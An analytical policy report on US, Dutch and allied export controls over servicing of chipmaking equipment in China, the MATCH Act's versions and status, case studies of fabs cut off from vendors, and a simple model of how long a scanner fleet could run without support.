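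On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for two older scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 BIS had claimed authority over exports of these models to advanced fabs if they contained any American content, but it had agreed to defer to the exporting country if that country controlled them. After the Dutch rule took effect, ASML applied to the Dutch government for licences instead of the US government. Because the NXT:1980i dominates China's immersion fleet, the change gave the Dutch government the main control over most of the scanners that China uses for its best chips. ASML also needs Dutch licences to supply spare parts and software updates for controlled scanners.

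A week before the takeover, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China lapse at the end of 2024. No general halt to servicing followed. Two years later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) still said that a future US law might take away ASML's right to serve Chinese customers. Dutch ministers do not discuss individual licences, so they may have refused some for particular fabs without saying so.

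The Dutch government could stop the servicing without new legislation by letting the licences expire. It could also renew them only for fabs that met some condition, such as admitting inspectors, though there is no public sign that it has tried this.

### December 2024

BIS tightened its rules again on 2 December 2024, with more attention to software. It required licences for certain programs that increase the output of advanced machines or let less advanced machines make advanced chips. It also clarified that export controls apply to software keys, the codes that unlock a product or renew permission to use it. A vendor now needs the same licence to send a key as to send the product itself.

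Expiring software keys could give vendors more control over machines than updates do, because software that needs a new key every year stops working when the old key expires. The effect depends on how many machines in Chinese fabs use such keys, and vendors do not publish that number.

The same package extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for China. BIS exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which it expected to impose adequate export controls. It did not exempt exports from Malaysia or Singapore, where several vendors have factories. A vendor might need a US licence to ship equipment from Singapore but not to ship the same equipment from Japan.

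As a result, American vendors are much more restricted than allied ones. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA need a licence to service an advanced Chinese fab, and BIS will normally refuse it. ASML and Tokyo Electron can largely still service such fabs, though they need licences for the machines, parts and software that their governments control. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tougher controls, complains that this puts American firms at a disadvantage. For an agreement, the difference means that the vendors with the most access to advanced Chinese fabs are those over which Washington has the least direct authority.

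### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act would give allied governments a deadline for closing the gap, and the United States would act if they missed it. The bill is meant to deny China chipmaking tools. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast says that China can't make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years.

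Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April. It defines servicing broadly, as any work on equipment or components, "whether in-person or remote". Its examples include installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software and firmware updates, training and troubleshooting. They also include process adjustments and sharing good maintenance practice, so the definition covers helping a fab produce more working chips as well as keeping its machines running. The list omits delivering spare parts because the bill controls them separately, as exports.

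The strictest provisions apply to "covered facilities". A fab is covered if it makes advanced chips and is in China or another country of concern, such as Russia or Iran. It is also covered if it belongs or once belonged to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment are covered too, as are many of these companies' affiliates and partners. An SMIC fab that makes simple chips for cars would therefore lose service, as would one that makes AI chips. That may suit a policy of denial, but an agreement limited to AI chips would need a narrower definition.

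Another provision of the bill would have governments refuse licences to export or service all immersion scanners and three other kinds of equipment anywhere in China. A fab that is not on the list of covered facilities could therefore still lose service from ASML's engineers.

The bill would exempt foreign-owned fabs that already exist when it becomes law, for as long as a company from outside the countries of concern owns and runs them. This would cover Samsung's plant in Xi'an and TSMC's in Nanjing, for example, but not a new foreign plant or one sold to a Chinese buyer. However, the exemption from the machine controls mentions exports but not servicing, so BIS would have to decide whether ASML could still repair the scanners in these fabs.

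US officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and facilities, and allies would have 150 days from the law's enactment to adopt matching controls. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards compliance. After that, the United States would have to impose its own controls on equipment from any ally that had not complied, and refuse licences for servicing at covered facilities.

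To do so, the bill would claim authority over almost any modern chipmaking machine. A foreign product shipped to China normally comes under US export rules when controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. The bill would lower this threshold to zero and also cover any product containing a chip presumed to be made with US technology, software or equipment. Tom's Hardware notes that almost every advanced chipmaking tool relies on some American technology. The bill would also allow the United States to act less directly, by restricting what a foreign vendor may do with essential American components. For example, the United States could put pressure on ASML by restricting its use of Cymer's lasers, without claiming authority over the whole scanner.

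If an ally later adopted equivalent controls, US officials could lift the American controls on that country's exports. Officials would have to restore the American controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own. The law would expire after five years.

### How the bill changed

On 13 April, Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Nine days later, the House committee took up a rewritten text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Both keep the original definition of servicing word for word, but they differ on other points.

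| Provision | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Servicing at listed facilities | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, no stated policy of denial |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already under US restrictions |
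| Existing foreign-owned fabs | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

The most important change for servicing is that the substitute no longer directs officials to refuse. Tom's Hardware had reported on 16 April that a softer draft kept the 150-day deadline and the five named companies, but the substitute changed both. It could still cover fabs owned by Huawei or Hua Hong if they made advanced chips.

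The substitute does not make entirely clear how servicing applications would be reviewed, though. One clause requires officials to certify that exports need a licence with a presumption of denial. The next requires them to certify that servicing needs a licence reviewed "under the same standard". This could mean that American and allied officials must use the same standard for servicing, or that servicing should face a presumption of denial too. The first reading fits the rest of the text better, because elsewhere the substitute applies the presumption only to exports and simply requires a licence for servicing. But a future administration that wanted to refuse every servicing application could cite the second.

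A licence requirement would be more useful for an agreement if it did not carry a policy of denial. Officials could then approve servicing visits only to fabs that admitted inspectors. If they had to refuse every application, they could not offer servicing in return for compliance.

Writing the controls into law would also make it harder for a president to offer to lift them in negotiations. Tom's Hardware explains that an administration can now loosen BIS's rules without asking Congress, but relaxing the Act's bans would require new legislation. Under all three texts, allies can get relief from US controls by adopting their own, but no clause lifts the controls in return for anything China does. A US president who wanted to offer China dependable servicing as part of an agreement would probably need Congress to amend the law first.

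The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The committee used the substitute as its base text and adopted one further amendment from Baumgartner by voice vote.

### Status in the defence bill

Supporters then tried to attach the Act to Congress's annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) carried a report that senior senators would add it, along with two bills on AI chips. By late August all three were in the Senate's version, but the White House and the technology industry opposed them, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026).

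The House and Senate still had to agree on a final text. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott's was the last approval needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills.

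Within days, the MATCH Act's passage looked less certain. On 8 December, IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister was then travelling to Washington to argue against it. His government had already called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

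The Act was not law at that point. Gallego expected Congress to keep restricting China's access to chip technology, so a delay would not necessarily end the bill's chances. The wording of any final version matters as much for servicing as whether it passes, because the April texts range from routine refusal of licences to case-by-case review.

### Which kinds of help can governments control?

Governments can control deliveries of spare parts fairly well, because a part has a sender, usually has a serial number, and crosses borders with customs papers. Penalties can be heavy. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei foreign-made drives without the required US licences. People who deliberately break US export controls can face up to 20 years in prison. The House substitute would have BIS write to the heads of foreign equipment makers to explain their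 obligations and the penalties.

Enforcement is weakest after delivery. US rules also restrict transfers within China, but if one Chinese fab quietly gives a part to another, the part doesn't go through customs. The vendor might notice the part in the wrong machine if it still services that machine.

Software updates and keys never pass through customs, but vendors control who receives them and normally keep records. The same is true of remote diagnosis through a vendor's own system. Visits by foreign engineers leave travel records and work orders. In all these cases, a government relies mainly on the vendor to obey the law and keep honest records. This is reasonable, because ASML or Tokyo Electron would risk a great deal by breaking the law for one customer.

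Advice by phone is much harder to control. The European Union's export-control regulation explicitly defines technical assistance to include help given by telephone, but it requires a licence for such assistance only in limited cases, mainly those involving weapons or military use. Ordinary advice about a commercial fab would usually not need one. A broader rule would still be difficult to enforce, because a short call between two engineers who know each other may leave no evidence of what they discussed.

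Prosecutors sometimes succeed. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former employee of ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia in breach of sanctions. Dutch police could arrest him, but they would not be able to arrest a retired engineer who was advising a fab while living in Shanghai.

The largest gap in the restrictions on US persons is that they do not cover the Chinese engineers whom vendors hire locally, since a Chinese citizen living in China is not a US person. Foreign governments can restrict these engineers' work through the vendor while it employs them, but lose that control if the engineers resign and join the fab.

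The MATCH Act would require a licence for "all servicing" at a covered facility. It does not limit the rule to vendors, so it could apply even to an SMIC technician repairing SMIC's own scanner. The House substitute would have officials build on General Prohibition 10, an existing US rule that forbids anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally. But the United States could do little to an SMIC technician who ignored these rules, and it has already put SMIC on the Entity List.

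Under an agreement, China's government could require fabs to record repairs by their own staff and let inspectors interview the technicians. It has no reason to do this to help enforce foreign export controls.

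## What happened to chipmakers that lost vendor support?

Governments have cut several chipmakers off from the companies that maintained their machines, with very different results. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker that was just starting up, wound down within months. YMTC was already selling flash storage chips in volume when its American vendors left in 2022, and it made record profits in early 2026. SMIC and the fabs linked to Huawei lost only some of their support and have expanded since. Russian fabs appear to be using second-hand parts to run ASML scanners that date from around 2000.

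In all of these cases, chipmakers were denied support, and nobody offered to send the vendors' engineers back in return for admitting inspectors. The cases can therefore show how fabs cope with a cut-off, but not whether they would accept such a trade.

| Chipmaker | What it lost, and from whom | State of the fab | After months | After years | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | US vendors' machines and service; ASML's engineers; its Taiwanese technology partner | Pilot line, months from full production | Production running down as materials ran out | Making memory again by 2024 | Good on the collapse, poor on the recovery |
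| YMTC, 2022 | Machines, parts and service from Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | Volume production | No known stoppage, but expansion interrupted | Among the world's largest flash makers; slower technical progress | Company accounts, but no yields |
| SMIC and Huawei-linked fabs, 2022 | Some US service and machines; Dutch and Japanese vendors stayed | SMIC in production; many Huawei-linked fabs new | 7-nanometre-class production continued | More capacity and a newer process | Chip teardowns and outside estimates |
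| Russian fabs, 2022 | Western vendors' parts and service | Old fabs, 90 nanometres at best | Traders imported used parts | Apparently still running | Customs records, almost nothing on output |

### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua was one of three companies that China was counting on to build a domestic memory industry. By late 2018 it had a $6 billion plant, about 1,000 employees and a pilot line making 5,000 usable wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). It was a few months from starting full production, which was to reach 60,000 wafers a month.

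On 30 October 2018 the US government put Jinhua on the Entity List. American prosecutors also accused it of stealing technology from Micron, a US memory maker. The timing was deliberate, since the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), noted that Jinhua was "nearing completion" of substantial capacity.

Most of Jinhua's equipment came from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, as DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua* noted. Applied's staff left on the day of the announcement, and the other two companies recalled their engineers. ASML, a Dutch company, pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second production line, even though the Entity List restricts American goods and technology and does not cover Dutch engineers. Many of the vendors' staff left so quickly that Jinhua's employees found out only afterwards.

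Jinhua meant to carry on, and Bloomberg found that Naura, a Beijing toolmaker, was still shipping equipment and that lorries were still delivering chemicals. But according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, the Financial Times reported early in 2019 that production would halt by March, about five months after the listing, because imported materials were running out. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers from UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that was developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, had also gone home.

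Nearly new machines don't wear out in five months. Jinhua seems to have stopped because it lacked materials and people who knew how to make the process work, and a shortage of spare parts may have had little to do with it. The case is good evidence that a new fab needs outside help to start, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a vendor stops repairing a fab's machines.

The stoppage also wasn't permanent. *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* (Han, November 2024) described Jinhua as competing in DDR4, an older type of memory, and as having "recently emerged from US sanctions". That phrase may refer to the criminal case, in which a US judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024. An acquittal does not remove a company from the Entity List. How Jinhua restarted and whose machines it used are not publicly known.

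### YMTC

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory chips, was already in volume production when the US rules of October 2022 began to apply to it. Within days, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam had begun withdrawing their staff or were preparing to, according to Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*. KLA and Lam pulled out dozens of support engineers and paused upgrades to YMTC's machines (SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, summarising the original report). Vendors also suspended support for machines already in the fab and stopped installing new ones (Mezha.Media's *American suppliers have suspended work with a major Chinese manufacturer*, 2022).

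The break lasted, at least for new business. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024), Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala of the research firm SemiAnalysis quote Lam's finance chief on a Chinese flash maker that had been "perhaps our largest customer". It "went away in '23", he said, and Lam later had almost no business with flash makers owned by Chinese companies.

Some observers expected YMTC to follow Jinhua. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* predicted that YMTC would eventually have to cut or even stop production if its own staff could not install and repair machines. It also assumed that ASML's employees could no longer help, but ASML had withdrawn only its US staff.

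YMTC was much better prepared than Jinhua. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Nikkei Asia report that more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers had worked full-time since 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain. No significant US controls applied to YMTC when this work began.

Even so, about a year after the vendors left, YMTC was urgently looking for Chinese replacements for parts in its Lam machines, including the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place during etching and deposition. It was also looking for foreign companies outside the United States to maintain its equipment. An unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties with domestic supplier* warned that if this failed, poor maintenance would gradually reduce the share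 of chips that worked.

The accounts YMTC published in August 2026, when it applied to list its shares, give a partial answer. 雅萱 (2026), in *日赚3.7亿、募资330亿碾压长鑫！长江存储IPO招股书里的"冰与火*, a Tencent News article, sets out the figures:

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.7 | −19.2 |
| 2024 | 45.2 | 6.8 |
| 2025 | 63.2 | 14.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 47.0 | 33.4 |

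The results at both ends of this table are limited evidence of the effect of losing American service, because market conditions also changed. The large loss in 2023 came in the first full year without that service, but also during a slump in memory prices that hurt the whole industry. The profit in early 2026, about $5 billion according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026), came during a boom.

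YMTC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.98 times its quarterly average for 2025, and the average price of its flash products was 2.73 times the 2025 average. The ratio of these figures is about 1.09, so YMTC sold roughly 9 per cent more flash than in an average quarter of 2025, assuming that flash made up the same share of revenue in both periods (it was 96 per cent in the later one). Nearly all the growth in revenue therefore came from higher prices, but output was still rising more than three years after the vendors left.

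The average cost of making each unit fell by 9 per cent over the same period. That doesn't fit well with the warning about yields, because a fab that throws away more chips has to spread its costs over fewer good ones. But it isn't conclusive, because YMTC does not publish yields, and 华尔街见闻's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026) reports that the company was using more of its capacity, which also lowers the cost per chip.

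The clearest damage is to YMTC's technical progress. Flash makers increase a chip's capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells. YMTC went from 64 layers in 2019 to 232 in 2022, but its most advanced chips in mass production in August 2026 had 267, according to 虎嗅网 (Huxiu)'s *长江存储IPO，会是"王者归来"序章吗* (2026). It added 168 layers in the three years before the cut-off and 35 in nearly four years after it. SK Hynix began mass-producing 321-layer chips in late 2024. Huxiu also blames the controls for interrupting YMTC's expansion and its move into more profitable markets.

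YMTC still became one of the world's largest flash makers. Its prospectus ranks it third by both shipments and sales in early 2026, whereas 虎嗅网 puts it third by shipments but fifth by revenue. The companies below the top two are close together, as 财经杂志's *长存控股闯关IPO* points out, so the order could easily change. KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch* cites an estimate that YMTC has about 12 per cent of the world's flash wafer capacity. An unnamed source in Jiemian News' *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* says YMTC has built one new fab and plans two more.

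YMTC's experience is the best evidence that a running fab can survive the loss of several major vendors. But YMTC makes flash memory, which depends more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography. Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition, so YMTC could replace much of what Lam provided. Its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a fab making AI chips if ASML withdrew support.

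### SMIC and Huawei-linked fabs

SMIC and the fabs linked to Huawei matter most for AI chips, but they never came close to losing all vendor support. In October 2022, KLA stopped servicing Chinese production lines that made advanced chips, and Lam removed its American engineers from China, according to S&P Global. ASML and Tokyo Electron could stay in China.

Some American help continued too. Until the rules changed in December 2024, Lam could legally sell an advanced Chinese fab an etching chamber made in its Malaysian factory, as long as no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. Patel and colleagues say Applied Materials and KLA used their Singapore factories in the same way. In March 2025, TrendForce's *ASML Moves Ahead with New Beijing Repair Hub in 2025* (2025) reported that Applied had just been forced to stop maintaining equipment for some Chinese customers,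 costing it $400 million in revenue that financial year. Applied must still have been doing a good deal of servicing in China more than two years after the supposed cut-off.

Fabs that lost vendor support could also get help from neighbouring fabs. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One was on the Entity List, and the other could import equipment because it officially made only older kinds of chip. They found similar pairs among companies linked to Huawei, including an unlisted start-up building across the street from a listed maker of advanced chips. They infer that the neighbours share equipment, but they have only satellite pictures of the buildings and no direct evidence of machines or parts moving between them.

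Output grew under these conditions. SMIC was shipping chips from its second 7-nanometre-class process in 2023, and it processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. The Huawei phone processor that Ahmad and Wagner took apart in 2026 was made on an even denser process. SMIC's technology kept advancing, though Patel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it was about five years behind TSMC's, and they repeat industry rumours of poor yields, especially on large chips.

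Nobody outside SMIC can say how much of that poor yield comes from lost servicing. Multi-patterning lowers yields even with perfect maintenance. But KLA makes the machines that find defects and check alignment, so losing its engineers should make problems slower to trace.

Many of the Huawei-linked fabs started up after the 2022 controls, which makes them harder to interpret. They grew because vendors were still supplying them, so they don't contradict the lesson of Jinhua. Patel and colleagues estimate that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, more than half of it from American companies.

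### Russian fabs, and aircraft without spare parts

Russian chipmakers lost far more of their support than SMIC did, but their technology is also much older. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine (*JOINT-STOCK COMPANY MIKRON*) describes Mikron, near Moscow, as having Russia's only serial production of chips down to 90 nanometres. Some restrictions came well before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. American measures in 2016 made servicing much harder for another chipmaker, Angstrem, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). A related company, Angstrem-T, was trying to start a production line with equipment bought from the American chipmaker AMD, and went bankrupt in 2019. It had been short of money for years before the restrictions, so they don't fully explain the bankruptcy.

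Small trading companies brought parts for ASML machines into Russia at least 170 times between February 2022 and the end of 2023, or about seven or eight deliveries a month for the whole country. The Dutch newspaper Trouw counted the deliveries in Russian customs records. The Moscow Times' *Russian firms bought Dutch microchip making machine parts via China* (2024) reports that the parts fit machines built from the late 1990s to the early 2000s.

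The traders were easy to replace. Western governments sanctioned one of them, AK Microtech, in July 2023. By August another company, Krafttek, was declaring imports of ASML equipment, which reached $1.8 million by late December. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia is importing ASML equipment in parts to produce microchips* (2024) traced many of the components to the PAS 5500, a 1990s scanner that ASML still supports elsewhere. Owners of old PAS 5500s around the world take them apart and sell the pieces online. The Insider also found more than $4 million of Applied Materials systems and parts reaching Russia through a Hong Kong company, although it calls some of them lithography systems, which Applied is not known for making.

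Experts told Trouw that a machine can break down after only a year without new parts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia uses old ASML machines to produce microchips for weapons against Ukraine*. Traders were still importing parts almost two years into the war, so somebody probably still had scanners worth repairing. But van Gerven (2024), in *Evidence of rudimentary Russian chip manufacturing operations surfaces*, notes that there is little direct evidence that Russia makes chips for its weapons. Customs records don't show how many wafers the fabs finish or how many of the chips work.

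China could not easily copy this method for its immersion scanners. The PAS 5500 has a large second-hand market because so many fabs have retired theirs, while most owners of immersion scanners still need them. A 90-nanometre process also tolerates a worn or badly matched part much better than multi-patterning does.

The same methods have a longer record in aviation. Iran had received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before the 1979 revolution ended US support. Its air force flew them through the war with Iraq in the 1980s, and a shrinking number for decades afterwards, by stripping some aircraft for parts, smuggling in other parts and learning to make a few itself. In 2007 the Pentagon stopped selling surplus F-14 parts to keep them from reaching Iran. Boeing and Airbus stopped supporting Russian airlines in 2022, and within months the airlines were dismantling some jets to repair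 others and buying parts through third countries. They carried about as many passengers in 2024 as in 2021, though they had trouble keeping some of their newest engines in service. Both countries' fleets declined slowly rather than stopping. A fab with dozens of identical scanners could also strip some to repair others. But an airline that loses one aircraft can still fly the rest, while a fab with only two machines for some step can't perform that step if both fail, even if it has plenty of parts from its scanners.

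### Japan's restrictions on South Korea, 2019

Jinhua ran out of materials long before its machines could have worn out, so cutting off consumables looks like a faster way to stop a fab. But South Korea's fabs kept running under Japan's 2019 restrictions, which are the best-documented test of this approach.

On 4 July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each contract to export three materials to South Korea. Exporters had previously used general licences that lasted up to three years. The materials were certain advanced photoresists, including those for EUV; hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch and clean wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used mainly in flexible screens. Japan had supplied more than 90 per cent of South Korea's photoresist and polyimide, and a little over 40 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride.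 Japan said it was acting for security reasons and that reviewing a licence application could take about 90 days.

Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist in early August. Its exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to almost nothing that month, and it did not approve the liquid form until November.

Samsung and SK Hynix used their stocks and looked for other sources. Samsung obtained some EUV photoresist from Belgium, where a Japanese company had a joint venture. Korean suppliers such as Soulbrain expanded their production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and the chipmakers approved the Korean product for some steps within months. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to less than $10 million in 2020. Photoresist was harder to replace, and Japanese companies remained the main suppliers, partly by making more of it in South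 Korea. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, its hydrogen fluoride makers had lost much of their best export market.

Japan's restrictions were much milder than those on Jinhua. Japan delayed exports without banning them, and it soon approved some of the photoresist, which would have been the hardest material to do without. Memory makers also had large stocks of unsold chips in 2019, so a short interruption would have cost them less than usual. Most importantly, Samsung and SK Hynix could buy from anyone else in the world, and they had engineers who could test a new chemical and adjust the process to suit it, while Jinhua was losing the engineers who could have done that.

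### Are new fabs easier to stop than running ones?

The cases suggest that withdrawing vendor support stops new fabs more readily than running ones. Before October 2022, vendors in China could also help plan a fab and sometimes developed its manufacturing process under contract, according to CSIS. A fab needs most of this help at the beginning. Once it is running, it has trained staff, a working process, a stock of parts and income from selling chips.

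However, the pattern rests mostly on Jinhua, which differed from YMTC in more than age. Jinhua was cut off first, with little warning, and lost its technology partner and its materials at the same time. YMTC had three years to prepare, and China's toolmakers were stronger by 2022. Preparation and timing, rather than age, might therefore explain why the two companies fared differently, and no case separates these explanations. YMTC has reportedly built a new fab since 2022, which suggests that preparation matters a lot, because an unprepared company in its position should have struggled to equip one.

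The distinction between new and running fabs may also hide part of the effect, because a running fab that installs more machines or introduces a new process needs some of the same help as a new one. YMTC kept making the chips it already knew how to make, but it added layers more slowly and had to interrupt its expansion. The threat of withdrawing vendor support might therefore be useful for an agreement that limited growth in AI chip production, even if it could not shut down existing lines.

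The surviving fabs also had a lot of help despite the cut-off. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) shows that China kept buying foreign equipment on a large scale. Fabs had also stockpiled equipment. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, both said that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less because they were still struggling to "digest" their earlier purchases of machines and spare parts. CSIS takes this to mean that many machines had not yet been installed. A fab can use such machines to expand later or strip them for parts, so its output in the first few years after a cut-off partly reflects what it bought beforehand.

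Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, thinks fabs already in operation would survive a complete withdrawal of servicing. At an event in November 2026, he said that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, someone else would immediately take over under another name. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers and the fabs were still working normally (王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*). He was arguing against a ban that would cost ASML money, and he did not name the fabs. YMTC fits his description, but a fab that works normally without American etching engineers can still depend on ASML for its scanners.

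Better data would settle much of this. The fabs know how many hours each machine runs, how long repairs take and what share of their chips work, but they publish almost none of it.

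## How long could a fab run without its vendors?

Forecasts for China's advanced fabs range from a complete stop within a year to hardly any interruption. Some unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk expect that without engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron, every machine would be out of action within a year and would never run again. The ChinaTalk writer thinks Chinese engineers would take over most of the work. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, is even more confident that others would step in. ASML has never publicly withdrawn from a fab that makes 7-nanometre chips, so none of these forecasts has been tested.

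### What each side assumes

The one-year figure is older than the MATCH Act. In 2024 the Dutch government seemed likely to let ASML's servicing licences lapse, and Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* carried a warning that advanced scanners might be inoperable the following year. The trade site Evertiq said outright that they would stop working from 2025. But the licences were due to expire at the end of 2024, so the 2025 date may only show when support would have ended, not how long a scanner can run without it. Servicing continued, so the forecast was not tested.

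A whole fleet would probably stop within a year only if its scanners needed regular maintenance that only ASML can do. The specialised six-monthly maintenance described in the American Enterprise Institute report could be an example. A fleet that missed two rounds might drift too far out of calibration to print fine layers, even if nothing had broken. Expiring software keys could have a similar effect. The forecast also assumes that engineers in China couldn't do the maintenance themselves, and that fabs could neither store nor smuggle enough parts.

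Fouquet assumes the opposite about the engineers. He made his prediction on stage with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. According to 王, he added that ASML would lose its accurate knowledge of the machines' condition and, with it, "control" over them. As reported, he did not say where another company would get laser chambers or Zeiss optics.

ChinaTalk, which is more concerned about parts than labour, acknowledges that nobody really understands how a cut-off would play out. It adds that if ASML's scanners did become inoperable, it might be the "death knell" for advanced chipmaking in China for some years. It therefore disagrees with the experts who gave the one-year figure more about how likely a stoppage is than about how bad it would be.

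ASML has by far the clearest commercial interest in this dispute. Up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China provided a third of its revenue in 2025, according to *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), on the Chinese technology news site 快科技. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said that the company held close to 100 per cent of the Chinese market for nearly 30 years, and that a country with no hope of buying foreign technology will double or triple its own efforts (观察者网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026)). Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, makes the same argument about the MATCH Act in Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026).

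Fouquet's claim is easier to believe in a weaker form, in which the scanners keep running but run worse. If another company could service them equally well from the day ASML left, customers would have little reason to pay ASML for the work now, and ASML would have little control to lose. Customers pay ASML billions for service, which suggests that its service is better than anything else on offer.

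The ChinaTalk writer doesn't sell scanners. He doubts that the MATCH Act would halt Chinese fabs, but still argues that anyone who wants the longest possible American lead should support it. His doubts are more persuasive because he isn't using them to oppose the bill. He doesn't name the experts he quotes, so readers can't check their interests.

Huxiu's forecast falls between the two. Fabs could keep some equipment running with their own teams, stored parts and outside repairers, but core repairs, difficult faults and software would become harder to handle over time, and the damage would appear gradually.

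### An illustrative model

A rough calculation with invented numbers helps show which assumptions matter. Suppose a company has 100 scanners, each with a vital module that fails on average once every two years. The company has 100 spare modules when the vendor leaves and uses 50 a year, so it can keep all the scanners running for two years. After that, each failure stops a scanner for good, and the number still working halves about every 1.4 years.

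Suppose local workshops can restore 80 per cent of the failed modules to as-new condition. The fleet then uses up only 10 modules a year. The whole fleet keeps running for ten years, then shrinks by half about every seven years.

In general, for N scanners with f failures each a year, S spares, and a share r of failures that local workshops can repair,

years at full strength = S / (N × f × (1 − r))

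halving time afterwards = 0.69 / (f × (1 − r))

| Share of failures repaired locally | Modules used up per year at first | Years at full strength | Halving time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2 | 1.4 years |
| 50% | 25 | 4 | 2.8 years |
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 6.9 years |
| 90% | 5 | 20 | 13.9 years |

Doubling the stock of spares doubles only the first period. Better repair lengthens both periods, and each improvement adds more time when the repair rate is already high. Raising the share of broken parts that are repaired from 80 to 90 per cent doubles both periods. ASML reused 90 per cent of returned parts in 2025, which suggests that repair on this scale is technically possible, but ASML could send a broken part back to the company that made it.

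Wear alone probably wouldn't stop scanners as quickly as the one-year forecast implies. Even with no spares and no repairs, 61 of the 100 scanners would still be running after a year. For nine in ten to stop in that time, the module would have to fail an average of 2.3 times a year in each scanner. The dispute therefore depends more on calibration and software, which could stop many machines at about the same time, than on how quickly parts wear out.

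Smuggling has a much larger effect when combined with repair. If traders could bring in 10 modules a year indefinitely, they would keep only 20 scanners running without any repairs, but all 100 if workshops could fix 80 per cent of failures.

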